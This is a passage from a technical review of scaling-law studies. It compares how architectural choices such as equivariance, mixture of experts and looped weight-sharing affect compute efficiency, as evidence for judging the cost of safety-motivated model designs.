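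The choice of baseline also affects whether a trend appears. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against LSTMs. Against ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant advantage, because they assume a mixture of experts is always twice as efficient. Similarly, a constrained design could appear to catch up as it scales only because its baseline scales badly.

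### Penalties that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separately measured gains from several improvements overestimated their combined gain. Multiplying separately measured penalties may also be an unreliable way to forecast the performance penalty of a safety-motivated model that combines constraints such as sparse attention, a concept module and simplified normalisation.

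One study reversed improvements one at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The older activation function required 1.17 times the compute to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the older position encoding 1.44 times, and moving normalisation from before each block to after it 1.87 times. An older form of normalisation and an older learning-rate schedule each required less than 10% more compute. Multiplying these effects gives a predicted 3.55 times the compute for a transformer without any of the improvements, but the measured figure was only 1.33 times. Including the step from the LSTM to the older transformer, the predicted figure is 21.7 times and the measured figure is 7.9 times.

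They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in the original, because the rest of the modern car was built around a different engine. Measuring the damage one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The figure of 1.33 comes from scaling laws fitted to many models, whereas the separate effects come from training runs at a single size. When the researchers also used individual training curves for the combined comparison, the older transformer needed 2.7 times the compute, much closer to the predicted 3.55, but the LSTM's figure fell from 7.9 to 5.9.

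Undoing four improvements at once is similar to imposing four constraints at once, so the result suggests that multiplying separately measured penalties will often overestimate the combined penalty. For example, if three constraints each require 1.5 times the compute, multiplying gives 3.4 times, but the true figure could be well below that. The penalty for a single constraint may also look larger when researchers insert a new module into a recipe tuned for plain transformers than it would in a model designed around that module.

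Constraints could also interact in the opposite way. A network that can't attend to distant tokens might compensate by carrying their information forward in recurrent memory, and a network without recurrent memory might rely more on attention. Either constraint alone could then reduce performance only slightly, while both together reduce it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues studied improvements that developers had already adopted together, so their work provides little evidence about constraints that block each other's workarounds. Measuring how much a combined design reduces performance requires training that design.

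### Symmetry: a strict constraint that can pay at scale

Some constraints rule out only wrong answers. When a molecule rotates, for example, the forces between its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network is built so that rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way, while an ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples. Many people expect such built-in knowledge to help when data are scarce and to stop mattering once an ordinary network has enough data and compute to learn it.

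Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on a simulation of colliding rigid objects. Given an object's position at two moments, the network had to predict its position at the next. They compared a standard transformer with one that has rotations, translations and reflections built in, at budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tried several model sizes at each budget. The fitted curves, with an irreducible loss of zero, were

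$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant model's loss was lower by roughly a factor of two at every budget. The two exponents are compatible within their uncertainty, so the advantage looks like a constant factor. According to these curves, the plain transformer needs about 12 times as much compute to match the loss that the equivariant model reaches at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under the central estimates, the plain transformer would catch up near 10²⁷ FLOP, but the overlap between the exponents makes this weak evidence of a crossover.

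Brehmer and colleagues also trained the plain transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples, a technique called data augmentation. This closed the gap with the equivariant model when unique examples were scarce and the model saw each one thousands of times. When data were plentiful, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model was still ahead at equal compute. Its advantage may be smaller in practice because the researchers counted theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model used its hardware less efficiently.

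Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building geometry into a network grows with scale. They trained four networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, each with one pass over 34 million examples. All four networks pass information between nearby atoms, but they differ in how much geometry they build in.

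| Network | Treatment of rotation | Data exponent | Size exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learned from examples | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Built in, using higher-order geometric quantities | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

With these exponents, the unconstrained network's penalty relative to EGNN grows about 1.7-fold for every tenfold increase in EGNN's compute. Relative to eSEN, it grows about 70-fold. The ordering also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, which partly addresses the concern about counting theoretical operations.

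They then tried to teach the symmetry to the unconstrained network by adding a training penalty for treating rotated copies of a molecule inconsistently. The compute exponent did not change. Each example now required five rotated copies as well as the original, so training took six times as much compute and the loss curve shifted to the right. In this experiment, building the symmetry into the architecture scaled better than encouraging it through training.

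The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so the table alone cannot show that symmetry caused the whole improvement. A cleaner comparison within eSEN also suggests that symmetry helped, since its exponent rose when the researchers allowed it to use higher-order quantities. However, the models were small enough to fit on one graphics processor. The researchers also took eSEN's training settings from earlier work, while they tuned the other three networks at about a million parameters.

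The two studies disagree about whether symmetry changes the exponent, though Ngo and Ravanbakhsh caution that the tasks are not directly comparable. The type of geometry a network represents may also matter. Brehmer and colleagues' transformer represents simple objects such as points, directions and rotations. In the molecular experiments, the network that used only vectors gained little over the unconstrained one, and the large gains came from networks with richer geometric descriptions.

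Both results concern problems with an exact, known symmetry, so the constraint removes no correct solution. Next-token prediction has no comparable rule, and requiring predictions to pass through readable concepts may exclude useful computations. The symmetry experiments show that strictly constrained models do not always perform worse at scale, but they give no reason to expect a gain from a constraint that does not match the structure of the data.

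### How far a small sweep can be trusted

Two architectures that tie in a small test can perform differently at larger scale. *Kunlun* (2026) compared its new recommendation system design, also called Kunlun, with a rival called InterFormer at three levels of compute. At the smallest level, each improved on a common baseline by 0.31%. At the largest, with 30 times the compute, Kunlun improved on it by 0.79% and InterFormer by 0.50%. The input features also changed between levels, so compute may not account for all of the difference.

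Sweeps become much less reliable beyond the sizes they include. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. They estimate that, at that scale, algorithmic changes since the LSTM had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Most of this reduction comes from the LSTM's lower exponent. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

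Scaling experiments can also be too small to be useful. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling experiments in particle physics, found that loss began to follow a power law only after a model had trained on a few hundred million simulated particle jets. Below that threshold, loss was of little use for predicting performance at high compute. If language models have a similar threshold, a sweep below it could rank designs by early behavior that has no bearing on large runs.

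Tuning each architecture fairly can take hundreds of training runs. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which researchers can compare a proposed language-model design with a standard baseline at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The first of its three protocols reuses the baseline's best settings and takes five runs. The second tries four to six model sizes at each budget, which takes 20 to 30 runs. The third also searches for the best learning rate and batch size, which takes 320 to 480 runs with the example grid of 16 combinations. The first protocol suits designs that resemble the baseline, but designs that differ more from it, as many safety-motivated ones do, are more likely to need the third.

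Large differences in exponent can be visible even when models are poorly tuned. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a thought experiment: if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would still be obvious. Small constant penalties are harder to establish. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers trained with a simple optimiser performed very poorly at batch sizes above 128. With a smaller batch and settings from more recent research, the same optimiser needed only 1.67 times the compute of the standard one. Training settings can therefore change the compute a design appears to need by far more than 10%, so a sweep that would expose a failure like the LSTM's could still miss a 10% compute penalty.

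## Mixture of experts and a forecast that was reversed

Training settings can hide a small compute penalty, and they can also reverse a forecast, as one choice about training text did for mixtures of experts. In 2022, the best available evidence implied that their advantage over ordinary transformers would shrink as models grew and eventually vanish. Later studies gave larger models more text and found that the advantage grows with scale.

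### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture of experts, a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The layer sends the vector through only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, usually weighted by the scores. Many designs also add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven routing, because experts that receive few tokens learn little.

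A model's active parameters are those that one token uses. In a dense model, the baseline here, every token uses every parameter. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters but barely changes the active number. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models with 16 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The total rose from 321 million parameters with one expert per layer to 5.0 billion with 32, but each token used 321 million in every model, so all the models needed about the same compute per token.

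Designers can also change the size of the experts. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) define granularity, G, as the hidden width of the ordinary feed-forward network divided by the hidden width of one expert. Compared with a layer of full-size experts (G = 1), a layer at G = 4 has four times as many experts, each a quarter of the size, and the router sends each token to four of them instead of one. Total and active parameters stay the same, but the number of possible choices for each token rises, for example from 64 (one of 64 full-size experts) to about 175 million (four of 256 quarter-size experts).

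*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates why this might help. Suppose a text can cover any of three topics in any of three languages. If the layer sends each token to one expert, it needs nine experts, one for each pairing. If it sends each token to two, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

### The 2022 forecast

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models. They took six dense models with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and replaced every other feed-forward network with between 2 and 512 full-size experts, sending each token to one. They tried three kinds of router: one that learned to score experts under a balancing rule, one trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule that assigned experts by the token's identity. Every model, whatever its size, trained on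 130 billion tokens. The losses fitted this law:

$$\log L = a\log N + b\log \hat{E} + c\,\log N\,\log \hat{E} + d$$

For a model with N active parameters, the loss is proportional to Ê raised to the power b + c log N, where Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because the gains level off at both ends of the range. The constant b is negative and c is positive, so the exponent moves towards zero as models grow. With the learned router, which performed best, doubling the number of experts cut the loss by about 2.4% in the smallest model and 1.3% in the largest.

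The exponent reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c), and beyond that size extra experts no longer help. This cutoff was 937 billion active parameters for the learned router, 85 billion for the reinforcement-learning router and 83 billion for the fixed rule.

Clark and colleagues said that these values held only for 130 billion tokens and expected the cutoffs to rise with more text. They also showed that the extrapolation was fragile, since a change of 0.01 in b would move the reinforcement-learning router's cutoff from 85 billion to 9 billion. As a check, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version with that router, and it clearly beat its dense counterpart. The highest cutoff was still about 700 times the size of the largest model in the sweep.

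The benefit also depended on the test text. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on the main validation text. It matched a dense model of 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and one of 535 million on The Pile, a public text collection.

### Why later studies reached the opposite conclusion

The largest difference was that the 2022 sweep trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. The smallest model got nearly 8,000 tokens per active parameter and the largest got 100. A model at the 937-billion cutoff would get about one token for every seven parameters, far below the compute-optimal 20 or so per parameter. Any model that size would be badly undertrained, and a mixture of experts would probably be hurt more because each expert is trained on only a share of the tokens. Consistent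 with this, when Clark and colleagues trained their smallest models on four times as much text in a side experiment, the dense model's loss fell by 0.05 nats and the 512-expert model's by 0.07.

Krajewski and colleagues varied the text as well as the model. They trained over 100 models on between 16 and 130 billion tokens, with 64 times as many parameters in the expert layers as each token used, and fitted

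$$L = c + b\,D^{-\beta} + \left(a + g\,G^{-\gamma}\right)N^{-\alpha}$$

where N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and γ here measures the effect of granularity. For mixtures of experts, α was 0.115 and β was 0.147. For dense models, α was 0.126 and β was 0.127. Enlarging the model alone therefore favours the dense design, while adding text favours experts. The 2022 sweep could measure only the first effect. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, and Clark and colleagues' is the only one without a term for training text.

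Krajewski and colleagues chose the best combination of N, D and G at each compute budget. They predicted that a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that this ratio would exceed 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Smaller experts widened the advantage. In the fitted law, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss due to finite size by about 8%. It also multiplies the number of experts the router must score, which adds a larger share of compute in small models. Krajewski and colleagues calculate that a router for 1,024 small experts adds 78% to the compute of a model whose vectors have 256 numbers, but only 5% when they have 4,096. Someone who tested small experts only in a tiny model could easily conclude that they waste compute.

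Training settings mattered too. Clark and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule and one batch size for all the models in their main sweep, and Krajewski and colleagues also kept a single peak learning rate. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as experts are added, and that a 32-expert model needs about 42% of the best rate for a dense model with the same active parameters. Not lowering the rate clearly hurt the 32-expert models.

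Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, went furthest with tuning. This team at the Chinese company Ant Group first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then used the resulting rules in a study of more than 300 models. They measured efficiency leverage (EL), the reciprocal of the compute penalty. Their fitted law is

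$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log C + \beta\log G + \gamma(\log G)^2}$$

Â is the share of experts that each token uses, slightly adjusted, and C is compute. The fitted d is −0.076, so the exponent becomes more negative as compute grows. Because Â is a small fraction, a more negative exponent raises the leverage. Leverage also rose as the share of experts used fell, down to 0.8%, the lowest share tested.

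Unlike Krajewski and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that loss fell and then rose again as experts became smaller, and that the best size stayed about the same at every budget. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of G. For the same expert, Tian and colleagues' G is half of Krajewski and colleagues', so their optimum of 8 to 12 corresponds to 16 to 24 on the older scale. Krajewski and colleagues tested values only up to 16, so they mostly missed the range where loss rises.

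| Study | Models | Training text | Advantage over dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 168 | 130 billion tokens for every model | Shrinks as models grow |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Over 100 | 16 to 130 billion tokens | 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, over 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Over 280 | 0.5 to 80 billion tokens | 2.8-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP with 32 experts |
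| Tian and colleagues | Over 300 | Grows with the budget | Over 7-fold at 10²² FLOP |

The three later studies agree that the advantage grows but disagree on its size. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and those of Krajewski and colleagues to differences in tuning, the range of expert sizes, and sparsity. Each token used 1/64 of the expert parameters in the older study's models, compared with 1/32 in theirs. Ludziejewski and colleagues used at most 32 experts, all full-size, which probably explains much of why their figure is lower.

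Tian and colleagues also tested their forecast on a larger run. They trained a mixture with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture used about a seventh of the compute, yet the final losses were within 0.01 nats of each other and its average benchmark score was slightly higher (45.5 against 44.0). But the mixture led by 16 points on one coding test and trailed by 12 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Both models trained on far more text than was compute-optimal, so the sevenfold difference in compute does not compare the designs at their most efficient.

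### A worked example

For a fixed number of experts, Ludziejewski and colleagues' scaling law takes the Chinchilla form, so readers can calculate the savings from its constants. The irreducible loss is 1.364 nats for every design.

| Experts | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.36 | 0.1817 | 53.98 | 0.1965 |
| 8 | 21.83 | 0.1676 | 119.9 | 0.2338 |
| 32 | 16.54 | 0.1557 | 234.7 | 0.2652 |

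With a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. Its loss is 1.364 + 0.637 (finite size) + 0.589 (finite data) = 2.590. An eight-expert model reaches the same loss with 0.73 billion active parameters and 13.7 billion tokens. Its loss from finite size is higher, at 0.714, but the extra text lowers its loss from finite data to 0.512. Training it takes 6 × 0.73 billion × 13.7 billion = 6.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 40% less than the dense model.

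Repeating the calculation at other budgets gives the following savings.

| Dense model's compute | Loss to match | Saving with 8 experts | Saving with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.26 | 30% | 57% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.59 | 40% | 64% |
| 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 2.16 | 49% | 70% |

The first two rows lie within the range of the experiments, whose largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The researchers held the 30 lowest-loss runs out of the fit, and the typical error on those runs was 0.004 nats. At 10²⁰ FLOP, that error is equivalent to about 3% of compute, far less than the savings.

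The saving grows because the scaling exponent for compute rises from 0.0944 for the dense model to 0.0976 with eight experts. Most of the advantage is a constant factor, close to what Zoubeirou a Mayaki's bound suggested. But the small change in the exponent cuts the compute penalty by another 14% for every hundredfold increase in compute.

With the same constants and D held at 130 billion tokens, as in the 2022 forecast, the eight-expert model's lead over a dense model with equal active parameters roughly halves, from 0.077 nats at 1 billion active parameters to 0.039 at 1 trillion. This calculation extends the newer law into the undertrained range, where Ludziejewski and colleagues found that it fits less well. Still, it suggests that the fixed amount of training text explains the downward trend, while the predicted cutoff depended heavily on a fragile extrapolation.

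The forecast was sound for the recipe it measured, in which every model trained on 130 billion tokens, but wrong for the recipe people later adopted, in which larger models train on more text. A safety-motivated design could be misjudged in the same way. If it needs more text than its baseline, a sweep with a fixed number of tokens would show a penalty that rises with scale, even if the design scaled well under its own best recipe.

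### The design in 2026

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Their fitted scaling laws describe how to design such a model, not how it compares with a dense one. They count only the compute of the forward pass, C, in which the model makes its predictions, and find that the best number of training tokens grows as C^0.456 and the best compute per token as C^0.544. A hundredfold larger budget therefore calls for about eight times as much text, the quantity that the 2022 sweep held constant. They also found that the range of designs with nearly the best loss widens as compute grows, so a large model can depart further from the ideal design than a small one with little increase in loss.

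In July 2025 Tian and colleagues described mixture of experts as a dominant architecture for scaling language models. They chose their definition of granularity to match leading models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers that release their models' weights. MiniMax's M2 is also a mixture of experts. This adoption shows that developers find the design worthwhile at current sizes, but it does not directly test the 2022 cutoffs. M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters, well below the lowest cutoff of 83 billion. The evidence against the forecast comes from the measured trend at matched compute.

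### Savings in compute, memory and running cost

A mixture that saves training compute can still need more memory. In the worked example at 10²⁰ FLOP, the eight-expert model has about 3.6 billion parameters in total, roughly twice as many as the dense model it matches. Tian and colleagues' mixture used a seventh of the dense model's compute per token but had nearly three times as many parameters. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking compute per token, active parameters (which a processor must read for each token) and total parameters (which the hardware must store). Three of their models needed almost the same compute per token but ranged from 5.3 to 10 billion total parameters.

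Mixtures of experts can sometimes outperform dense models even when memory is the limit. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model and mixtures of two and four experts, all with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute. The mixtures had fewer active parameters, so they could train on more text, and they reached a lower loss. After training, the two-expert mixture needed 36% less compute per token than the dense model, and the four-expert mixture needed 61% less. As a rule of thumb, Ludziejewski and colleagues propose that a mixture of E experts, for E up to eight, will beat a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens.

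This advantage disappears when the training budget is large and memory is small. The table shows the best number of experts under their law for the memory of a consumer graphics card, a data-centre processor and a server with eight such processors.

| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
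| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

With a fixed amount of memory, adding experts leaves fewer active parameters. A developer with a large budget can already train the largest dense model that fits in that memory on plenty of text, so training on more text does little to make up for the lost active parameters.

Savings in FLOP may also not translate into savings in time. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' small models, experts an eighth of the usual size gave the lowest loss for a given training time, but at a sixteenth the routing overhead outweighed the gain. None of these laws includes the additional time needed to move tokens between processors that hold different experts.

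## Experiments that reuse weights across layers

Weight sharing across layers lets a model use the same stored parameters several times on each token, whereas a mixture of experts stores more parameters than it uses on any one token. A looped transformer passes its vectors through one block of layers r times. This takes as much compute as r separate blocks but stores the parameters of only one. A model that runs 12 layers twice therefore stores half the weights of an ordinary 24-layer model and does about the same arithmetic.

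Unlike ALBERT, most recent designs loop only the middle layers and keep separate layers at the start to process the input and at the end to make the prediction. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has two layers at each end and loops the four between them. Reusing weights saves memory and lets a small model take more steps before it answers, but it also moves reasoning into vectors that people cannot read.

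### What an extra pass is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the performance lost to looping with 116 training runs at six budgets, from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model executed 20 layers per token. The baseline had 20 separate layers. The looped models had two separate layers at each end and a middle block of eight, four or two layers, which they ran two, four or eight times, respectively. At a given width and budget, all four designs used nearly the same compute per token and trained on nearly the same amount of text, but they stored different numbers of parameters.

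The researchers fitted all the runs with the Chinchilla law, but put an effective parameter count, N_eff, in place of N:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}} + N_{\text{once}}$$

N_once counts the parameters that each token uses once, and N_rec counts those in the loop. The exponent φ measures how much extra passes add to the model's capacity. If φ were 1, a block run four times would be as good as four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

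Suppose the 20-layer baseline has 1 billion parameters, or 50 million per layer. The looped model with r = 4 stores eight layers, which is 400 million parameters, plus about 10 million in a small component that feeds the input back into each pass. Each of its four looped layers is equivalent to 4^0.46, or 1.89, ordinary layers. Adding the four layers at the ends gives 11.6 layers, or 580 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter looped model thus performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

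Those figures imply a compute penalty of 1/0.58, or about 1.7. The looped model predicts only as well as an ordinary model 0.58 times the size of the baseline, and training that smaller model on the same text takes 0.58 times the compute. According to this law, the penalty is the same at every scale, because φ does not depend on compute.

| Passes | Layers in the loop | Parameters relative to baseline | Loss gap across the six budgets (nats) | Loss gap at the largest budget (nats) | Compute penalty implied by φ = 0.46 |
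|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.029 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.051 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.092 | 2.2 |

Within the sweep, φ was fairly stable, at 0.44 for the three smaller budgets and 0.49 for the three larger ones. Further runs with 18 and 24 executed layers gave a pooled value of 0.47.

### A constant gap or a constant penalty

Schwethelm and colleagues then trained a baseline and a four-pass model with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, roughly 20 times the largest budget in the sweep. The baseline's loss was 2.047 and the four-pass model's was 2.108. The gap of 0.061 nats is within the 0.05 to 0.08 range of the smaller runs, and the researchers present this as a sign that the gap persists.

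A persistent gap means that the compute penalty grows with scale, because the baseline's reducible loss shrinks. If the penalty had stayed at 1.7, the gap should have narrowed to about 0.04 nats. The baseline fit gives an irreducible loss of 1.56 and a γ of about 0.13, so a gap of 0.051 nats at the top of the sweep corresponds to a penalty of 1.7, and a gap of 0.061 nats at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP corresponds to a penalty of 2.8. If the gap stayed at 0.061 nats up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the penalty there would exceed 100. If φ stayed at 0.46, the penalty would still be 1.7.

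One pair of runs cannot settle which forecast is right. The wide gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated runs at the top of the sweep differed by only a few thousandths of a nat. But both models had the same width and trained on the same 47 billion tokens, or about 41 per baseline parameter. That is roughly three times the optimal ratio under the fitted law, and training on so much text hurts the design with fewer parameters most. The irreducible loss is also poorly known. When the researchers refitted the law to the four smaller budgets, their estimate of this loss rose from 1.57 to 1.85, which would make the penalty at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP about 9. Determining which forecast is right would take several pairs of runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, with the best model size for each design.

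### The training method changes the penalty

Schwethelm and colleagues repeated part of the sweep with two common changes to looped models. Both lowered the loss, but they moved φ in opposite directions.

Backpropagation normally works backwards through every pass to find how each one contributed to the error. Truncated backpropagation does this only for the last half of the passes, which cuts training compute per token by about 30% and lets the model train on more text. With truncation, φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, probably because the early passes no longer get an accurate learning signal. The model is wider to make up for the weaker loop, so it takes more compute to run.

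Hyperconnections carry two parallel versions of the token vectors from pass to pass and mix them with learned weights. With four passes, this adds only 32 parameters. φ rose to 0.65, and the two-pass model matched or beat the baseline at some budgets. The comparison favours looping somewhat, because the baseline did not have hyperconnections.

For the four-pass model, the fitted values imply that truncation and hyperconnections each lower the training penalty from about 1.7 to about 1.4. Truncation reduces the compute needed per token, and hyperconnections make each pass more useful. φ is therefore a good measure of the loop itself but can be misleading as a measure of the training penalty.

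The penalty for sharing weights depends on the whole recipe, including the training method and the connections between passes. Chen and colleagues measured a penalty of only 1.06 to 1.08 for running a block twice, compared with 1.3 here. *UpLoop* (2026) describes a looped model trained on a staged schedule. With 371 million parameters, it reached a lower loss than an ordinary 438-million-parameter model that used the same training compute.

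### What each comparison holds equal

The best-known looped models look much stronger than these penalties suggest. Huginn and Ouro (a family of 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter models that loop their entire stack of layers) often match much larger ordinary models on benchmarks. Their developers compared them with models that have the same number of parameters but use far less compute.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) shows how much the possible baselines for a looped model differ. Its looped model follows Ouro's design, with 1.4 billion parameters and four passes in training. An ordinary model with the same number of parameters needs about a quarter of the training compute per token. An ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters takes as much compute to run as the looped model does at three passes, but the looped model still takes 1.4 times as much compute to train.

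*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack et al., 2026) compares looped models with ordinary transformers that have the same number of parameters, at four sizes. The looped models loop the middle third of their layers eight times, and a constraint on the connection between passes keeps the vectors from growing out of control. All the models at a given size trained on the same text. The looped models' advantage in loss shrank from 0.12 nats at 140 million parameters to 0.05 at 1.3 billion, while their advantage on Core, an average over 22 language tasks, grew from 1.0 to 3.0 points.

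A looped model with 770 million parameters nearly matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion on Core, scoring 25.1 against 25.5. The looped model runs a third of its layers eight times and is trained with truncated backpropagation, so it needs about 2.4 times as much compute per training token as an ordinary model of the same size. It therefore used about 45% more training compute than the larger model.

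Prairie and colleagues also fixed the parameter count and asked how best to divide a compute budget C between more text and more passes. The best number of passes rose roughly as C^0.40 and the best amount of text as C^0.78. At 140 million parameters, the looped model scored slightly below the unlooped one on Core at 10¹⁸ FLOP (7.6 against 7.9) but above it at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (16.2 against 15.0). At 370 million parameters, the looped model also scored lower at small budgets and higher at large ones.

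This crossover appears only because the comparison fixes the unlooped model's size. At the largest budget, the 140-million-parameter model would train on roughly 500 tokens per parameter and would gain little from more text, so a developer with enough memory would build a larger model instead. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that adding separate layers generally gave better quality for the training compute when tokens per parameter were held fixed and the model could grow. In the same set of experiments, at a fixed model size, a two-pass model trained on less text could beat an ordinary model trained on more.

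Comparing models by stored parameters also leaves out the compute and memory needed to run them. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that a model of about 1.1 billion parameters that runs its middle block eight times needs 6.4 times the compute per generated token of an unlooped model of the same size. It also needs a much larger attention cache, the stored record of earlier tokens used to generate new ones, so a processor with 80 GB of memory could serve 16 long conversations at once instead of 105.

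### Looping inside a mixture of experts

A dense looped model cannot match its baseline in both parameters and compute. A looped mixture of experts can, because the designer can narrow the model to offset the compute of the extra passes, then add experts to replace the lost parameters without adding compute.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SMELT*, used this method to match compute per token, total parameters and the size of the attention cache. In one pair of models, the baseline had 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model also had 12 layers but ran the middle six twice. It had vectors of 1,056 numbers and 288 experts per layer, which brought its compute within 3% of the baseline's and its parameters within 0.4%.

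The looped models had lower loss than their unlooped counterparts at all four sizes trained, up to 54 billion total parameters. Separate scaling laws for the two designs had exponents of 0.250 with looping and 0.237 without. The looped design needed 7% to 10% less compute than the baseline at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15% to 18% less at 10²¹, so its compute penalty was below 1 and fell with scale.

The trend is less certain beyond 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, where the experiments ended. At 10²² FLOP, the estimated saving was about 20%, but for two of the three levels of sparsity the interval ran from zero to around 50%. The looped design also had an irreducible loss 0.005 nats higher. The researchers attribute this to noise in the fit, but if the difference were real, the looped design would eventually do worse.

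In *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets*, Bai, Qin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained two pairs of mixture-of-experts models, with 69 billion and 51 billion total parameters, on a trillion tokens each. The larger pair used roughly 2.6 × 10²² FLOP per model, more than ten times the top of the range in *SMELT*. With parameters and compute matched, the looped models scored higher on all four benchmarks, by an average of 1.2 points in the larger pair and 2.3 in the smaller. The paper reports benchmark scores for these runs but not losses, so the results cannot be converted into a compute penalty.

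They ran smaller experiments to find where the gain came from. Cutting a direct connection from the layers before the loop to the layers after it removed about two thirds of the looped model's advantage in loss. Adding experts to replace the lost parameters helped at every loop length they tried, but it was not essential. When both designs used a form of hyperconnections, the looped model without extra experts still had the lower loss (1.784 against 1.810), with 11.9 billion total parameters against 14.5 billion.

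Both teams found that two passes worked better than three or more. With compute fixed, each further pass requires a narrower model or fewer separate layers.

| What the comparison holds equal | What differs | Who made it | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters and text | Looped model uses more compute | Prairie and colleagues, Huginn, Ouro | Better |
| Stored parameters and compute | Unlooped model trains on more text | Prairie and colleagues | Worse at small budgets, better at large ones |
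| Depth and compute, dense models | Looped model stores fewer parameters | Schwethelm and colleagues | Worse, with a penalty of 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Parameters and compute, mixtures of experts | Width, and how many experts or separate layers | *SMELT*, Bai and colleagues | Better |

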